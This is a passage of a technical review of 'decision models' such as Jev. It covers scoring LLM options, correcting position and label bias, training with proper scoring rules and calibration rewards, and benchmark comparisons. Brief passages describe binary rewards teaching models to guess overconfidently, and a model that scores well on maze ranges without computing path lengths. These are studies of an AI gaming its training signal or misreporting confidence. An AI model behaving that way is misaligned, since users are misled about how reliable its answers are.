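Zhou and colleagues also timed the two methods. Ordinary generation took 1.32 to 1.44 times as long as reading the scores, partly because the model usually produced a second token to end its reply. When they limited generation to one token, it took only 1.03 to 1.04 times as long. Avoiding text therefore saves very little time on one question with a one-letter answer. A parallel sampler saves more time when there are many questions, or when the LLM would otherwise write at length.

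Rastogi ran the broadest comparison, training five readouts on Qwen3-0.6B with the same data. They ranged from the LLM's own letter scores, which add no learned numbers to the model, to a version of Clef's readout with 27 million. All five got between 81.3% and 82.0% on the kinds of task they had trained on. Replacing the backbone with a model about seven times larger raised accuracy by 4 points on those tasks and by 11 points on unfamiliar ones. He ran each configuration only once, so small differences between the readouts could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the effect of the larger backbone.

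On the unfamiliar tasks, the LLM's own letter scores did slightly better than the other readouts. Their lead over a simple alternative came entirely from a reading test with options labelled A to D, where the letter scores were 76.1% accurate and the alternative was 66.3% accurate. When Rastogi replaced the capital letters with symbols, without retraining the model, accuracy fell to 59.3%. He attributes the advantage to what the LLM learned about answer letters during its original training. That training presumably included many exam questions in this format.

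*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that, on the backbone Qwen3-8B, small readouts trained to recognise malicious software beat the LLM's answer-token probabilities by 0.045 in AUROC. The LLM had no training on the task, so the result is a good reason to train a model when a company has enough labelled examples, but it doesn't show that one kind of readout is inherently better.

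### Decisions from unmodified LLMs

If the readout matters so little, an LLM should be able to choose among options without being trained as a decision model. Li and Wagle tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small open LLM. With their numbered-option method, it answered 188 of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly, or 81.4%. It got the same score when it generated its answers as text. An open decision model called reflex, made by giving the same LLM extra training, scored 79.7%. That is four fewer correct answers, too small a difference to conclude that the training does harm, but the training did not clearly help.

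Training helped the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B more. Its accuracy rose from 22.2% to 60.5% on a test of identifying a bank customer's intention from 77 options. Li and Wagle conclude that training is useful mainly for small models and specialised tasks.

Geuter and colleagues compared open LLMs with Jev. They wrote a test of 2,352 questions, OpenDecisions, and gave each system a score that combines accuracy and calibration. Jev scored 80.1, and Gemma 4 31B, an open LLM from Google, scored 79.6 without any training for decisions. The two also had similar average accuracy on seven public datasets. The result shows that a model can perform this well without a secret architecture, although Jev's size is unknown and it might be smaller and cheaper than Gemma.

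After training on about 260,000 decisions, Gemma scored 89.0. That score is probably too high, because some of the training questions came from the same program that generated about a quarter of the test, though with different random values. One LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, also supplied many of the training answers and was on the panel that checked the test's answers. Gemma's score before training, 79.6, doesn't have this problem. Adjusting the backbone accounted for most of the improvement, while training only the readout brought little or none, which agrees with Rastogi's finding.

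The scores read from an unmodified LLM can depend on how the options are ordered and labelled, which is a serious weakness of this method. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Nokia, tested eleven LLMs on two tasks with 20 options each. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 33% of the answers changed. The LLMs tended to favour certain positions in the list and certain labels, such as "Yes" over "No", whatever the state contained.

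The AnyJev system corrects for both without retraining the LLM. To correct for position, it asks the same question repeatedly, moving the options along the list each time until every option has occupied every place, and then averages the results. Suppose "technical" should score 1.0 and "billing" should score 0.8, but the LLM adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. With "technical" first, the scores are 1.5 and 0.8, and "technical" wins. With "billing" first, they are 1.0 and 1.3, and "billing" wins. The averages are 1.25 for "technical" and 1.05 for "billing", which restores the original difference of 0.2. AnyJev averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which has the same effect.

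To correct for an LLM's bias toward certain labels, AnyJev records the average probability the LLM gives each label over many inputs and divides most of it out. If "Yes" averages 0.6 and "No" averages 0.4, a new answer with those same probabilities gives little information about the new case, so AnyJev changes it to about 0.53 and 0.47. Zhang and colleagues warn that this correction lowers accuracy when one label is correct far more often than the others. If nearly all of a company's tickets really are routine, for example, a high average for "routine" correctly reflects how common they are.

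Reversing the order of the options changed about 33% of answers. Moving the options around cut that share to 14% on one task and 18% on the other, and raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 points respectively. All eleven LLMs improved on both tasks. Some answers still changed, which shows that the bias doesn't always add a fixed amount to each position. On JevBench, where most lists are much shorter, this correction made no measurable difference to accuracy.

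The full procedure needs one forward pass for every position, or 20 passes for 20 options. Zhang and colleagues devised a rule for stopping early. It reduced the average to about 11 of 18 passes in one test and 9 of 20 in another, while keeping disagreement with the full procedure below 1%. In two other tests, the rule could not guarantee that level of agreement.

### Is Jev an LLM?

TypeSafe is right that Jev is not an LLM if the term means a model that answers by generating text. But this definition classifies Jev by its output. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the same set of weights wrote answers as text and supplied probabilities for the options. It would be odd to call that network an LLM when it generated text but not when the program read its scores. Only TypeSafe knows whether Jev's network could also generate text.

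For a developer, whether a model reasons before it chooses matters far more than whether its maker calls it an LLM. An LLM can write out intermediate steps and use them to reach its answer, which a single forward pass does not allow. When Li and Wagle let Qwen3.5-4B reason within a token limit before choosing, its accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4% to 94.8%, with the same backbone and options.

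Jev's interface is still useful. Someone who wants the same service from an open LLM has to choose the labels, get the prompt format right, check the answer mass and deal with the effects of option order. Each step can fail without a visible error, as the gpt-oss example shows. A decision interface eliminates faults like the 55 invalid replies in the science test, and Rao reports that developers like the fixed format. Tang and Zheng also say that such an interface can be valuable without a new mechanism behind it.

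That defence supports buying Jev for convenience, price or speed, but it doesn't support the claim that TypeSafe has invented a new kind of model. To test that claim, Tang and Zheng suggest comparing backbones of similar cost under three conditions: no training for the task, ordinary training, and training aimed at calibrated probabilities. Researchers can run the experiment on open models, but only TypeSafe can run it on Jev.

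## Training a model to report honest probabilities

Suppose a support ticket mentions both a failed payment and a server error, and 60% of tickets like it belong with the technical team. If a model answers "technical", the honest probability to report is 0.60. Whether a model learns to do this depends on how its training scores the answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. When the right answer is known, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If "technical" is right 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on average whether the model states a confidence of 60% or 99%, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that declining to answer earns the same as a wrong guess, so a model loses nothing by guessing.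 "So the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure," Damani says in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's computer science department.

The problem is worse if the probability a model reports is also its probability of picking that answer. A model that picks "technical" with probability 0.60 and "billing" otherwise earns 0.52 on average. At 0.99 it earns 0.598, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty.

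### Scoring rules that reward honesty

The Brier score avoids this by scoring the probability itself. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true chance of yes is p and the model reports q, the expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

With a true chance of 0.7, an honest report and an exaggerated one compare as follows:

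| Reported probability | Loss if yes (70% of cases) | Loss if no (30% of cases) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.2941 |

The exaggerated report does better most of the time, but it loses so much in the other 30% of cases that honesty wins on average. This holds for every value of p, since the expected loss can be rewritten as:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

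The first part is zero only when q equals p. The second, 0.21 in this example, comes from the uncertainty of the question, and no model can reduce it without more information.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper, such as using the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (0 or 1) as the loss, instead of the squared difference. When the true probability is 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives an average absolute loss of 0.42 and reporting 0.99 gives only 0.304, so the model would learn to report probabilities that are too extreme.

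Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is proper too. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. In the example, it averages 0.61 for the honest report and 1.39 for the exaggerated one. Ordinary training on labelled examples therefore already rewards honest probabilities, and the idea is an old one. The main difference between the two losses is that the penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1 under this form of the Brier score but has no upper limit under cross-entropy.

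Neither rule requires knowing the true probability, only what happened in each case, because the averages emerge over many cases. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tested this in *this-that-model-1.0*, using a simulation where an unreliable mechanism sometimes replaced the intended move with a random one. Their model had to give the probability that a move would avoid a collision. It saw only one outcome per question during training, but the researchers could calculate the true probability. The squared difference between the model's probability and the true one averaged 0.025, compared with 0.096 for a predictor that always gave the overall average. The model also beat a rule that used the mechanism's stated reliability and ignored the surroundings, so it had learned to do more than copy a number from the prompt.

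A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its actual probability estimates, but it can't make up for information the model lacks. If 30% of all tickets are urgent, a model that gave every ticket a 30% chance of being urgent would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish the urgent tickets from the rest.

### What TypeSafe discloses about RLCD

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). In his launch post, Almeida contrasts it with training on human preference and training on verifiable rewards, which a program can check. RLCD is meant to produce "epistemically honest probabilities", meaning ones that reflect how much the model knows.

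RLCD does differ from training on human preferences, since a rater can prefer a confident answer to a more accurate "probably". It differs less from training on verifiable rewards, because someone still has to know the right answer to score a probability, and the published methods that most resemble RLCD add a calibration term to a verifiable reward. Tang and Zheng list training with proper scoring rules among the older work that decision models build on.

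TypeSafe hasn't published the reward or the training data. Tang and Zheng conclude that public evidence can't separate the effect of RLCD from the effects of Jev's size, data and architecture.

TypeSafe also hasn't explained why the method needs reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is useful when a model has to write text before anyone can score it. A decision model calculates the probability of every option directly, so a developer with labelled answers can minimise the Brier score or cross-entropy without having the model try out answers. TypeSafe may have a good reason for using reinforcement learning, such as learning from the eventual results of decisions.

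Readers who search for the method may also find an unrelated one from 2023 with the same initials, Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation.

### Adding calibration to a correctness reward

Damani and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the clearest example of a calibration reward in July 2025, more than a year before Jev's release. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), trains an LLM to reason in writing, give an answer and then state its confidence, q. The reward is:

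correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model gains nothing under this reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p². An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, and one that is certain to be wrong earns 0, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

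The proof fails if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier term. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for deliberate nonsense. Decision models don't have this problem because they give probabilities for all the options instead of choosing one answer and rating their confidence in it, so their developers can safely use cross-entropy.

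The MIT group trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open LLM, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training with a correctness reward alone produced 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while RLCR produced 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03.

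On six datasets that the model hadn't trained on, training with the correctness reward made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. Training with RLCR instead lowered it to 0.21, a large improvement, but stated confidence and actual accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. Jev's customers write their own questions, many of them presumably unlike anything in its training data, so calibration on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how well such training would serve them.

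### Confidence after written reasoning

RLCR asks the model to state its confidence in words. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied the probability that an LLM gives to its answer token, which is closer to what a decision model returns. They trained three sizes of the open LLM Qwen3 on 500 examples per task, covering common-sense questions and content moderation. The largest, with eight billion parameters, gave these results on the common-sense questions it had trained for:

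| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Cross-entropy on labelled answers | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Correctness reward, with written reasoning | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| The same, with a calibration term | 82.4% | 0.106 |

The correctness reward improved accuracy most but left the model nearly as overconfident as before. To find out why, the researchers had the untrained models answer each training question 64 times. In 95% to nearly 100% of the replies, the models gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows, so it had almost no cautious answers to strengthen.

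They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the answer token mostly repeats it. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the text points to an answer and is little help in judging whether the answer is true.

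Their remedy trains the answer token separately. The target is 100% for the chosen option if it is right, and an even split between all the options if it is wrong. They chose an even split because pushing the wrong answer's probability any lower could make the final answer contradict the reasoning before it.

This term reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't train the model to report honest probabilities. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 70% of the time. The target is 1 when the answer is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, so the model should learn to report 0.85 instead of 0.7. With five options, it should learn to report 0.76. The term is a useful correction for models that would otherwise report 0.99, but it isn't a proper scoring rule.

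The result for plain cross-entropy is more relevant to Jev, which doesn't write out its reasoning. Training with this standard loss on 500 labelled examples cut the ECE on these questions by almost two thirds, so a new kind of reinforcement learning isn't necessary to get much better probabilities from an LLM.

### How developers train open decision models

Several open decision models use ordinary losses. Cheng and colleagues trained this-that-model-1.0, which has about two billion parameters, with a mixture of cross-entropy and the Brier score. The Brier score keeps a few confident mistakes from dominating training. For questions whose only label was a simulated outcome, they used a form of reinforcement learning that draws 32 answers from the model's probabilities and estimates the Brier score from them.

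Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to use "none of the above", the kind of option that Jev handled badly in the terrorism database. They added it to some training questions and removed the correct answer from only some of those to make it the right choice, so the model couldn't treat the option's presence as a hint. They don't report a separate test of how well this worked.

JevLite, the model behind the 0.972 result on scam calls, combines the same two losses and adds temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number after training. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, so the ranking stays the same but the model becomes less confident. A developer chooses the number that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues'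 AnyJev system also uses temperature scaling.

After temperature scaling, JevLite and the rival model that Ren and colleagues had trained to write its answer both had an ECE of 0.050, according to Tang and Zheng. JevLite's training for honest probabilities therefore gave it no advantage in calibration once both models had received this correction, which takes little compute.

The closest public imitation of RLCD is a model by Anthony Maio, built on the small LLM Qwen3-0.6B. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) describes its reward. The model picks an option and receives 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. Suppose the option "technical" is right 70% of the time. If the model gives it a probability of 0.60, the average reward for picking it is 0.10, and training raises the probability.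 At 0.80 the average reward is −0.10, and training lowers the probability. At 0.70 the average reward is zero, and training has no average effect on the probability. With the standard form of REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning method Maio used, the average update moves the model in exactly the direction that reduces the Brier score.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared Maio's model with its untrained base on tasks such as identifying emotions and political views in text. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every category equally. The median score was 0.278 for the base and 0.361 for the trained model. Calibration hardly changed, with the median expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.144 to 0.128. On the median task, the trained model gave almost no answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. An untrained LLM with about seven times as many parameters reached a macro-F1 of 0.550.

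The experiment shows that the training helped a very small model choose better. Ibrahim and Zaki had no version of the model trained on the same data with plain cross-entropy, so the experiment can't show whether the calibration reward was responsible. It also provides little evidence about TypeSafe's method, since Maio had to guess what the reward was from its name and stated aim.

Training can also produce good scores without the understanding they seem to imply. On a set of spatial puzzles, this-that-model-1.0 improved from 41% to 84% after Cheng and colleagues trained it on 60,200 new questions of the same kinds. They then asked it two questions about the shortest path through each of 300 mazes: which of five ranges the length fell into, and whether the length was even or odd. When the model chose the correct range, it answered the even-or-odd question correctly 51.3% of the time, about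 the rate expected from guessing. It had learned to recognise which mazes belonged in each range without working out the length.

### Learning from the model's own reasoning

All these methods need known answers or outcomes to learn from. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, used an LLM's own reasoning instead. LLMs often choose better after reasoning at length, so the researchers trained one to reach the same conclusions immediately. They call the resulting models SII-Decision.

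Training on a question works as follows:

1. The LLM reasons about the question twice, independently.
2. At the end of each chain of reasoning, the program reads the probabilities of the option labels and ignores any answer the LLM goes on to write.
3. The program averages the two sets of probabilities. If one chain gives "technical" 0.98 and the other gives it 0.10, the target is 0.54.
4. The same LLM sees the question again without the reasoning. Cross-entropy training moves its immediate probabilities towards the target.
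5. A small penalty discourages the LLM from drifting too far from its original probabilities, so that it forgets less of what it already knew.

The training target never includes the correct answers, and the researchers keep questions that the LLM got wrong, so any question with a list of options can be used. The larger model, SII-Decision-27B, trained on 39,279 questions. Adding more helped little, partly because the questions that the LLM wrote for itself were too easy for it to learn anything from them.

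Duan and colleagues measured accuracy on JEVal, their own benchmark of decisions in English and Chinese:

| Backbone | Without reasoning | With reasoning | SII-Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.37% | 70.73% | 71.92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.81% | 79.49% | 79.24% |

The smaller model scored 10.6 points higher than its backbone did without reasoning, and the larger one scored 5.4 points higher. Both did about as well as their backbones did with reasoning, while answering in a single pass. Some of the gain could come from reading the label scores directly, since the backbones wrote their answers as text. But on a set of newly written questions, where the researchers read the label scores both before and after training, SII-Decision-27B still gained about seven points, so the training itself helps.

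The method need not make a model badly overconfident, even though it copies the near-certain probabilities that Yaldiz and colleagues found at the end of reasoning. Averaging two chains of reasoning makes the copied probabilities less extreme when the chains disagree. The model also has to give similar immediate answers to questions that look alike before any reasoning. If reasoning leads to "technical" on 70% of similar tickets, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "technical" a probability of 0.70.

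That figure is an honest estimate of what the LLM would conclude after reasoning, so it is only as good as the reasoning. The results fit this explanation. SII-Decision-27B, whose backbone reasons better, had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.084 for the 4B model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger backbone did much worse than Jev even with reasoning, and the training lowered its accuracy.

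The training works best on tasks where reasoning mostly consists of weighing the evidence for each option, such as recognising what a customer wants or which emotion a text expresses. SII-Decision-27B recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on several such tests, but a quarter or less on two hard exams, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Many questions on these exams require intermediate results, such as the steps of a calculation, and training on the final answer doesn't teach a model to produce them all in one pass.

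## How accurate Jev's decisions are

In the launch post, Almeida claims that Jev achieves "similar levels of intelligence on System One tasks" to existing LLMs. TypeSafe supports this with its own tests. According to Tang and Zheng, these tests use sample workflows and compare Jev with the average answer of two of the most capable LLMs. The company has published no results on public benchmarks, which have known answers and which outsiders can repeat.

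A company that already uses an LLM will want to know how often Jev agrees with it, because that shows how many of its software's decisions would change after a switch. But agreement doesn't show how often Jev is right. Suppose the frontier models' answer is correct for 90% of support tickets and Jev agrees with it on 90%. Jev's accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own, to 100%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong and gets those tickets right.

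Measuring accuracy by agreement with a reference model also favours models that resemble it. Duan and colleagues had several models choose interests for 898 social media accounts from a list of 20, then compared their choices with those of an LLM called Qwen3-Max. Of the interests that either model picked for an account, Jev and Qwen3-Max both picked 54% on average. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3-Max both picked 65%, but they belong to the same family and may therefore tend to make similar choices. Nobody checked the users' actual interests, so the test can't show which model was more accurate.

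### JEVal

Duan and colleagues' main benchmark, JEVal, contains 11,257 items with known answers, taken from 36 existing datasets in ten domains, including law, medicine, finance and the use of software tools. Two experts inspected the datasets and removed items that didn't work as decisions. When the researchers had to write the list of options themselves, they shuffled it. They took at most 200 items from each of 58 subtasks so that a few huge datasets wouldn't dominate. Most items are Choice questions, with 2 to 255 options and a median of five. About a sixth are in Chinese and the rest are in English.

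They tested 25 configurations: 16 decision models, five LLMs told to answer without reasoning, and four LLMs that reasoned first. The LLMs wrote their answers as text, and an invalid reply counted as wrong. These are the main results on the 10,938 Choice and Noul questions:

| Model | Reasons first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | no | 80.93% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 80.37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | no | 79.92% |
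| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | yes | 79.69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 79.49% |
| SII-Decision-27B | no | 79.24% |
| Jev | no | 78.38% |
| Kev-27B | no | 77.17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 73.81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 72.83% |

GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost LLM from OpenAI, answered about 280 more questions correctly than Jev, a gap too large to be due to chance. SII-Decision-27B beat Jev by only 94 questions, and a different sample might reverse that result. SII-Decision-27B is also the researchers' own model. Jev did clearly better than the open LLMs Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash when those models had to answer without reasoning, and slightly worse when they could reason.

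The accuracy of Kev, an open imitation of Jev, rose with its size, from 49.63% with 0.8 billion parameters to 68.90% with 4 billion, 70.87% with 9 billion and 77.17% with 27 billion. Several other small imitations scored below 40%.

JEVal supports Almeida's claim if "existing LLMs" means good mid-priced ones. It left out the strongest models of the autumn, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and ran the two GPT-6 models it did test without reasoning.

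### Where decision models do well and badly

On questions about long documents, SII-Decision-27B and Kev-27B were the two most accurate of the 25 configurations, and reasoning hardly improved the LLMs' accuracy. On questions about which tool an agent should use, SII-Decision-27B scored within half a point of the best result. In these domains, the input usually contains the evidence, and the model has to pick the option that the evidence supports.

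In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model scored three to six points below the best LLM. Jev was the best decision model in medicine and finance, and SII-Decision-27B was the best in law. Duan and colleagues think these questions require specialist knowledge that decision models lack. Every model did badly at predicting personal preferences, with none scoring above 54%.

A model can miss evidence even when it is in the input. In a separate test on LongBench, a set of questions about long texts, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for texts of around 20,000. The two LLMs in the test were also less accurate on very long texts.

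Jev's results vary just as much within medicine. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), two versions of Jev averaged 61.6% and 62.3% across the datasets, compared with 66.3% for the open LLM Gemma 4 31B. Jev scored above 94% on two datasets. On another, which depended on numerical measurements, it scored between 20.7% and 27.6%, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%. A hospital can therefore learn very little from the 62% average about how Jev would do on a particular task.

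### Simulated surveys and elections

Some researchers use language models to simulate people, which takes many small decisions. Duan and colleagues gave models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked how each person had answered a question. Across 277,500 predictions, Jev was right 37.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 37.9% of the time without reasoning and 40.4% with it, while SII-Decision-27B scored 39.9%. The scores are probably low and close together because demographics don't determine most of a person's opinions.

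The researchers then simulated the 2024 US presidential election with SII-Decision-27B. They created about 330,000 voters, each with a home state, five demographic attributes and recent posts from a real social media user. The model estimated each voter's probability of choosing Kamala Harris over Donald Trump, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by state to predict Harris's vote share there.

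The simulation correctly predicted the winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC), including 12 of 15 in battleground states. An earlier simulation, in which the LLM GPT-4o-mini wrote out each vote, got 46 right, including 11 in battleground states. However, the decision model's errors in vote share were about twice as large as the earlier simulation's, since a simulation can give a candidate 70% in a state where she won 55% and still predict the right winner. The largest errors were in states with few simulated voters, such as Wyoming and Alaska.

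All four wrong calls gave Harris a state that Trump won. Two preliminary runs with Jev also overestimated her share, as did the GPT-4o-mini simulation, so switching to a decision model didn't remove the lean towards the Democrats. Most states are easy to call, which makes the number of correct calls less impressive. SII-Decision-27B's backbone also came out long after the election and may have been trained on the results, whereas GPT-4o-mini came out before it.

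### Easy tests and harder ones

Some early studies of Jev reported that it matched much more expensive LLMs. Tang and Zheng found that this often happened on saturated tests, which are so easy that every strong model gets nearly everything right. In one, Jev and five LLM configurations each answered 20 scientific questions correctly on all five attempts. In another, Jev and every competing model passed all 63 checks. In a third, Jev got 212 to 214 of 216 requests right, compared with 215 or 216 for an LLM from DeepSeek.

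Models with such results could still differ in true accuracy. A model that gets 63 out of 63 could have a true accuracy of only 95%, within the usual statistical margin. With a perfect score on 20 questions, it could be as low as 86%, and asking the same 20 five times doesn't narrow the margin much.

Jev scored lower than other models on several harder tests. ContractNLI tests whether a model can tell if a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Jev scored 77.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.2%. Jev also trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at extracting facts from police crash reports.

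Jev can outperform a smaller LLM on harder tests. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* compares it with Qwen3.8-27B, which had to answer without reasoning, on 37 public datasets. Jev did better on 27, worse on nine and the same on one. Both scored 96.5% on film reviews, a nearly saturated test. On WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, Jev scored 91.4% and Qwen 76.3%.

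The same researchers found that Jev's accuracy varied widely between languages. On a reading test available in 122 language varieties, Jev scored 97.2% in English and a median of 91.1% across all varieties, but only 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

### Labelling text for social science

Social scientists often need labels for thousands of texts, such as whether a message is polite or which political side a newspaper leans towards. Accuracy is misleading when a label is rare. In one test by Denney and DiGiuseppe, 53 of 322 BBC news articles were about conflict. Qwen3.8-27B marked 15 articles as conflict and was right about six. Its accuracy was 83%, even though it missed 47 of the 53 conflict articles. A program that never marked anything as conflict would have been 84% accurate.

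F1 avoids this problem by combining two figures. Precision is the share of marked articles that really belong to the category, here 6/15 or 0.40. Recall is the share of the category that the model found, here 6/53 or 0.11. F1 is:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories. Qwen's macro-F1 is 0.18, which is a much better description of its performance. Researchers often multiply macro-F1 by 100 and report it in points.

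Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev and 19 LLMs on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 texts. They used three tasks as a pilot and based their conclusions on the other 15. Jev did worse than the best LLM on 14 of the 15, with a median gap of 11.6 macro-F1 points. The gap was statistically significant on 12. The tasks varied widely, as these examples show:

| Task | Random guessing | Jev | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
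| Features of Indian English | 3.3 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Ideology in books | 33.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Changes in a word's meaning | 50.0 | 68.3 | 84.9 |
| Political leaning of news media | 33.3 | 65.4 | 82.6 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 56.1 | 75.0 |
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 26.9 | 31.4 |

Jev's lead on Indian English could be due to chance. The median gap of 11.6 points somewhat overstates Jev's disadvantage, because Ibrahim and Zaki chose the best of the 19 LLMs separately for each task, using the same texts they then used to compare it with Jev. A researcher starting a new project wouldn't know in advance which LLM would do best. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the LLM with the highest median score, reached 66.9 points, still substantially more than Jev's 58.1. Jev had a higher median score than five of the LLMs.

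A conventional classifier can still beat Jev and the LLMs when enough labelled examples exist. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model from an earlier study did better than the best LLM on nine of the 17 tasks with a published result. It scored 71.6 on empathy, where neither Jev nor any LLM did better than random guessing. The empathy labels evidently follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples but the written instructions don't convey.

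### Seven political-science studies

Denney and DiGiuseppe got a more favourable result when they repeated seven published studies with Jev, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. They compared each model's answers with human judgments. For answers on a scale, they used correlation, which is 1 when the model's scores rise exactly in line with the human ones and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Task | Measure | Jev | Luna | Qwen |
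|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tweet about content moderation? (2021) | accuracy | 89.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| The same question for tweets from 2023 | accuracy | 76.2% | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets about court rulings | correlation | 0.740 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| Type of terrorist attack | accuracy | 71.5% | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| Which survey answer shows more knowledge? | F1 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
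| Economic position of British manifestos | correlation | 0.97 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Position of speeches on coal subsidies | correlation | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Which party is further right? | correlation | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.755 |
| Level of democracy in a country | correlation | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Jev did clearly worse than Luna in the two studies on tweets and the one on manifestos and speeches, and clearly better in the studies on terrorist attacks and democracy. In the other two studies, the difference was too small to be sure which was better. Jev generally did better than the older LLMs in the original studies, though GPT-4 beat it on tweet sentiment and GPT-4o beat it on the speeches. On the BBC articles, Jev's F1 of 0.32 was higher than Luna's or Qwen's, but ConfliBERT, a model built for texts about conflict, scored 0.68.

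Ibrahim and Zaki's results differ from Denney and DiGiuseppe's largely because the two studies compared Jev with different LLMs. Ibrahim and Zaki used the best of 19 LLMs, a group that included the most expensive ones, while Denney and DiGiuseppe used a mid-tier LLM and an open one. Both sets of results are consistent with Jev being about as accurate as a decent mid-range LLM.

The last two studies in the table gave the models no evidence to read. In the study of parties, the model saw the names of two parties and had to choose which was further to the right. The researchers built a scale from nearly 348,000 of these comparisons. In the study of democracy, it saw a country's name and a question, such as one an expert would answer about that country's institutions in 2023. Jev got the highest score in both studies, which suggests that decision models aren't always weak when the evidence isn't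 in the input. Jev seems to have learned a good deal about politics, so its weakness in medicine, finance and law may be specific to those subjects.

Jev's results might also reflect memorized ratings, since the expert ratings of parties and countries were public before TypeSafe released it. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that all three models may have learned these ratings in training. All three did worse on democracy ratings that had changed since the previous year, as expected if they partly relied on older ratings.

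### Decisions that need intermediate steps

Tang and Zheng suggest that Jev's results may be weaker because it can't write down intermediate steps. To divide 200 by 19 and round to the nearest whole number, a person might first work out that 19 goes into 200 ten times with 10 left over, and then that 10 is more than half of 19, so the answer is 11. A model that answers in a single forward pass has to do all of this within a fixed number of layers, however many steps the question needs.

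Duan and colleagues tested Jev on 100 division problems like this one, whose results were all close to the point where rounding changes the answer. Jev chose the exact answer 44 times and came within one of it 97 times, so it could estimate the result but often missed the last step. Qwen3.8-27B got 53 right without reasoning and 98 with it. On 100 problems that gave the area of a square or circle and asked for its side or radius, Jev got 39 right, while Qwen got 45 right without reasoning and 99 with it. Qwen's weights and the questions stayed the same, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

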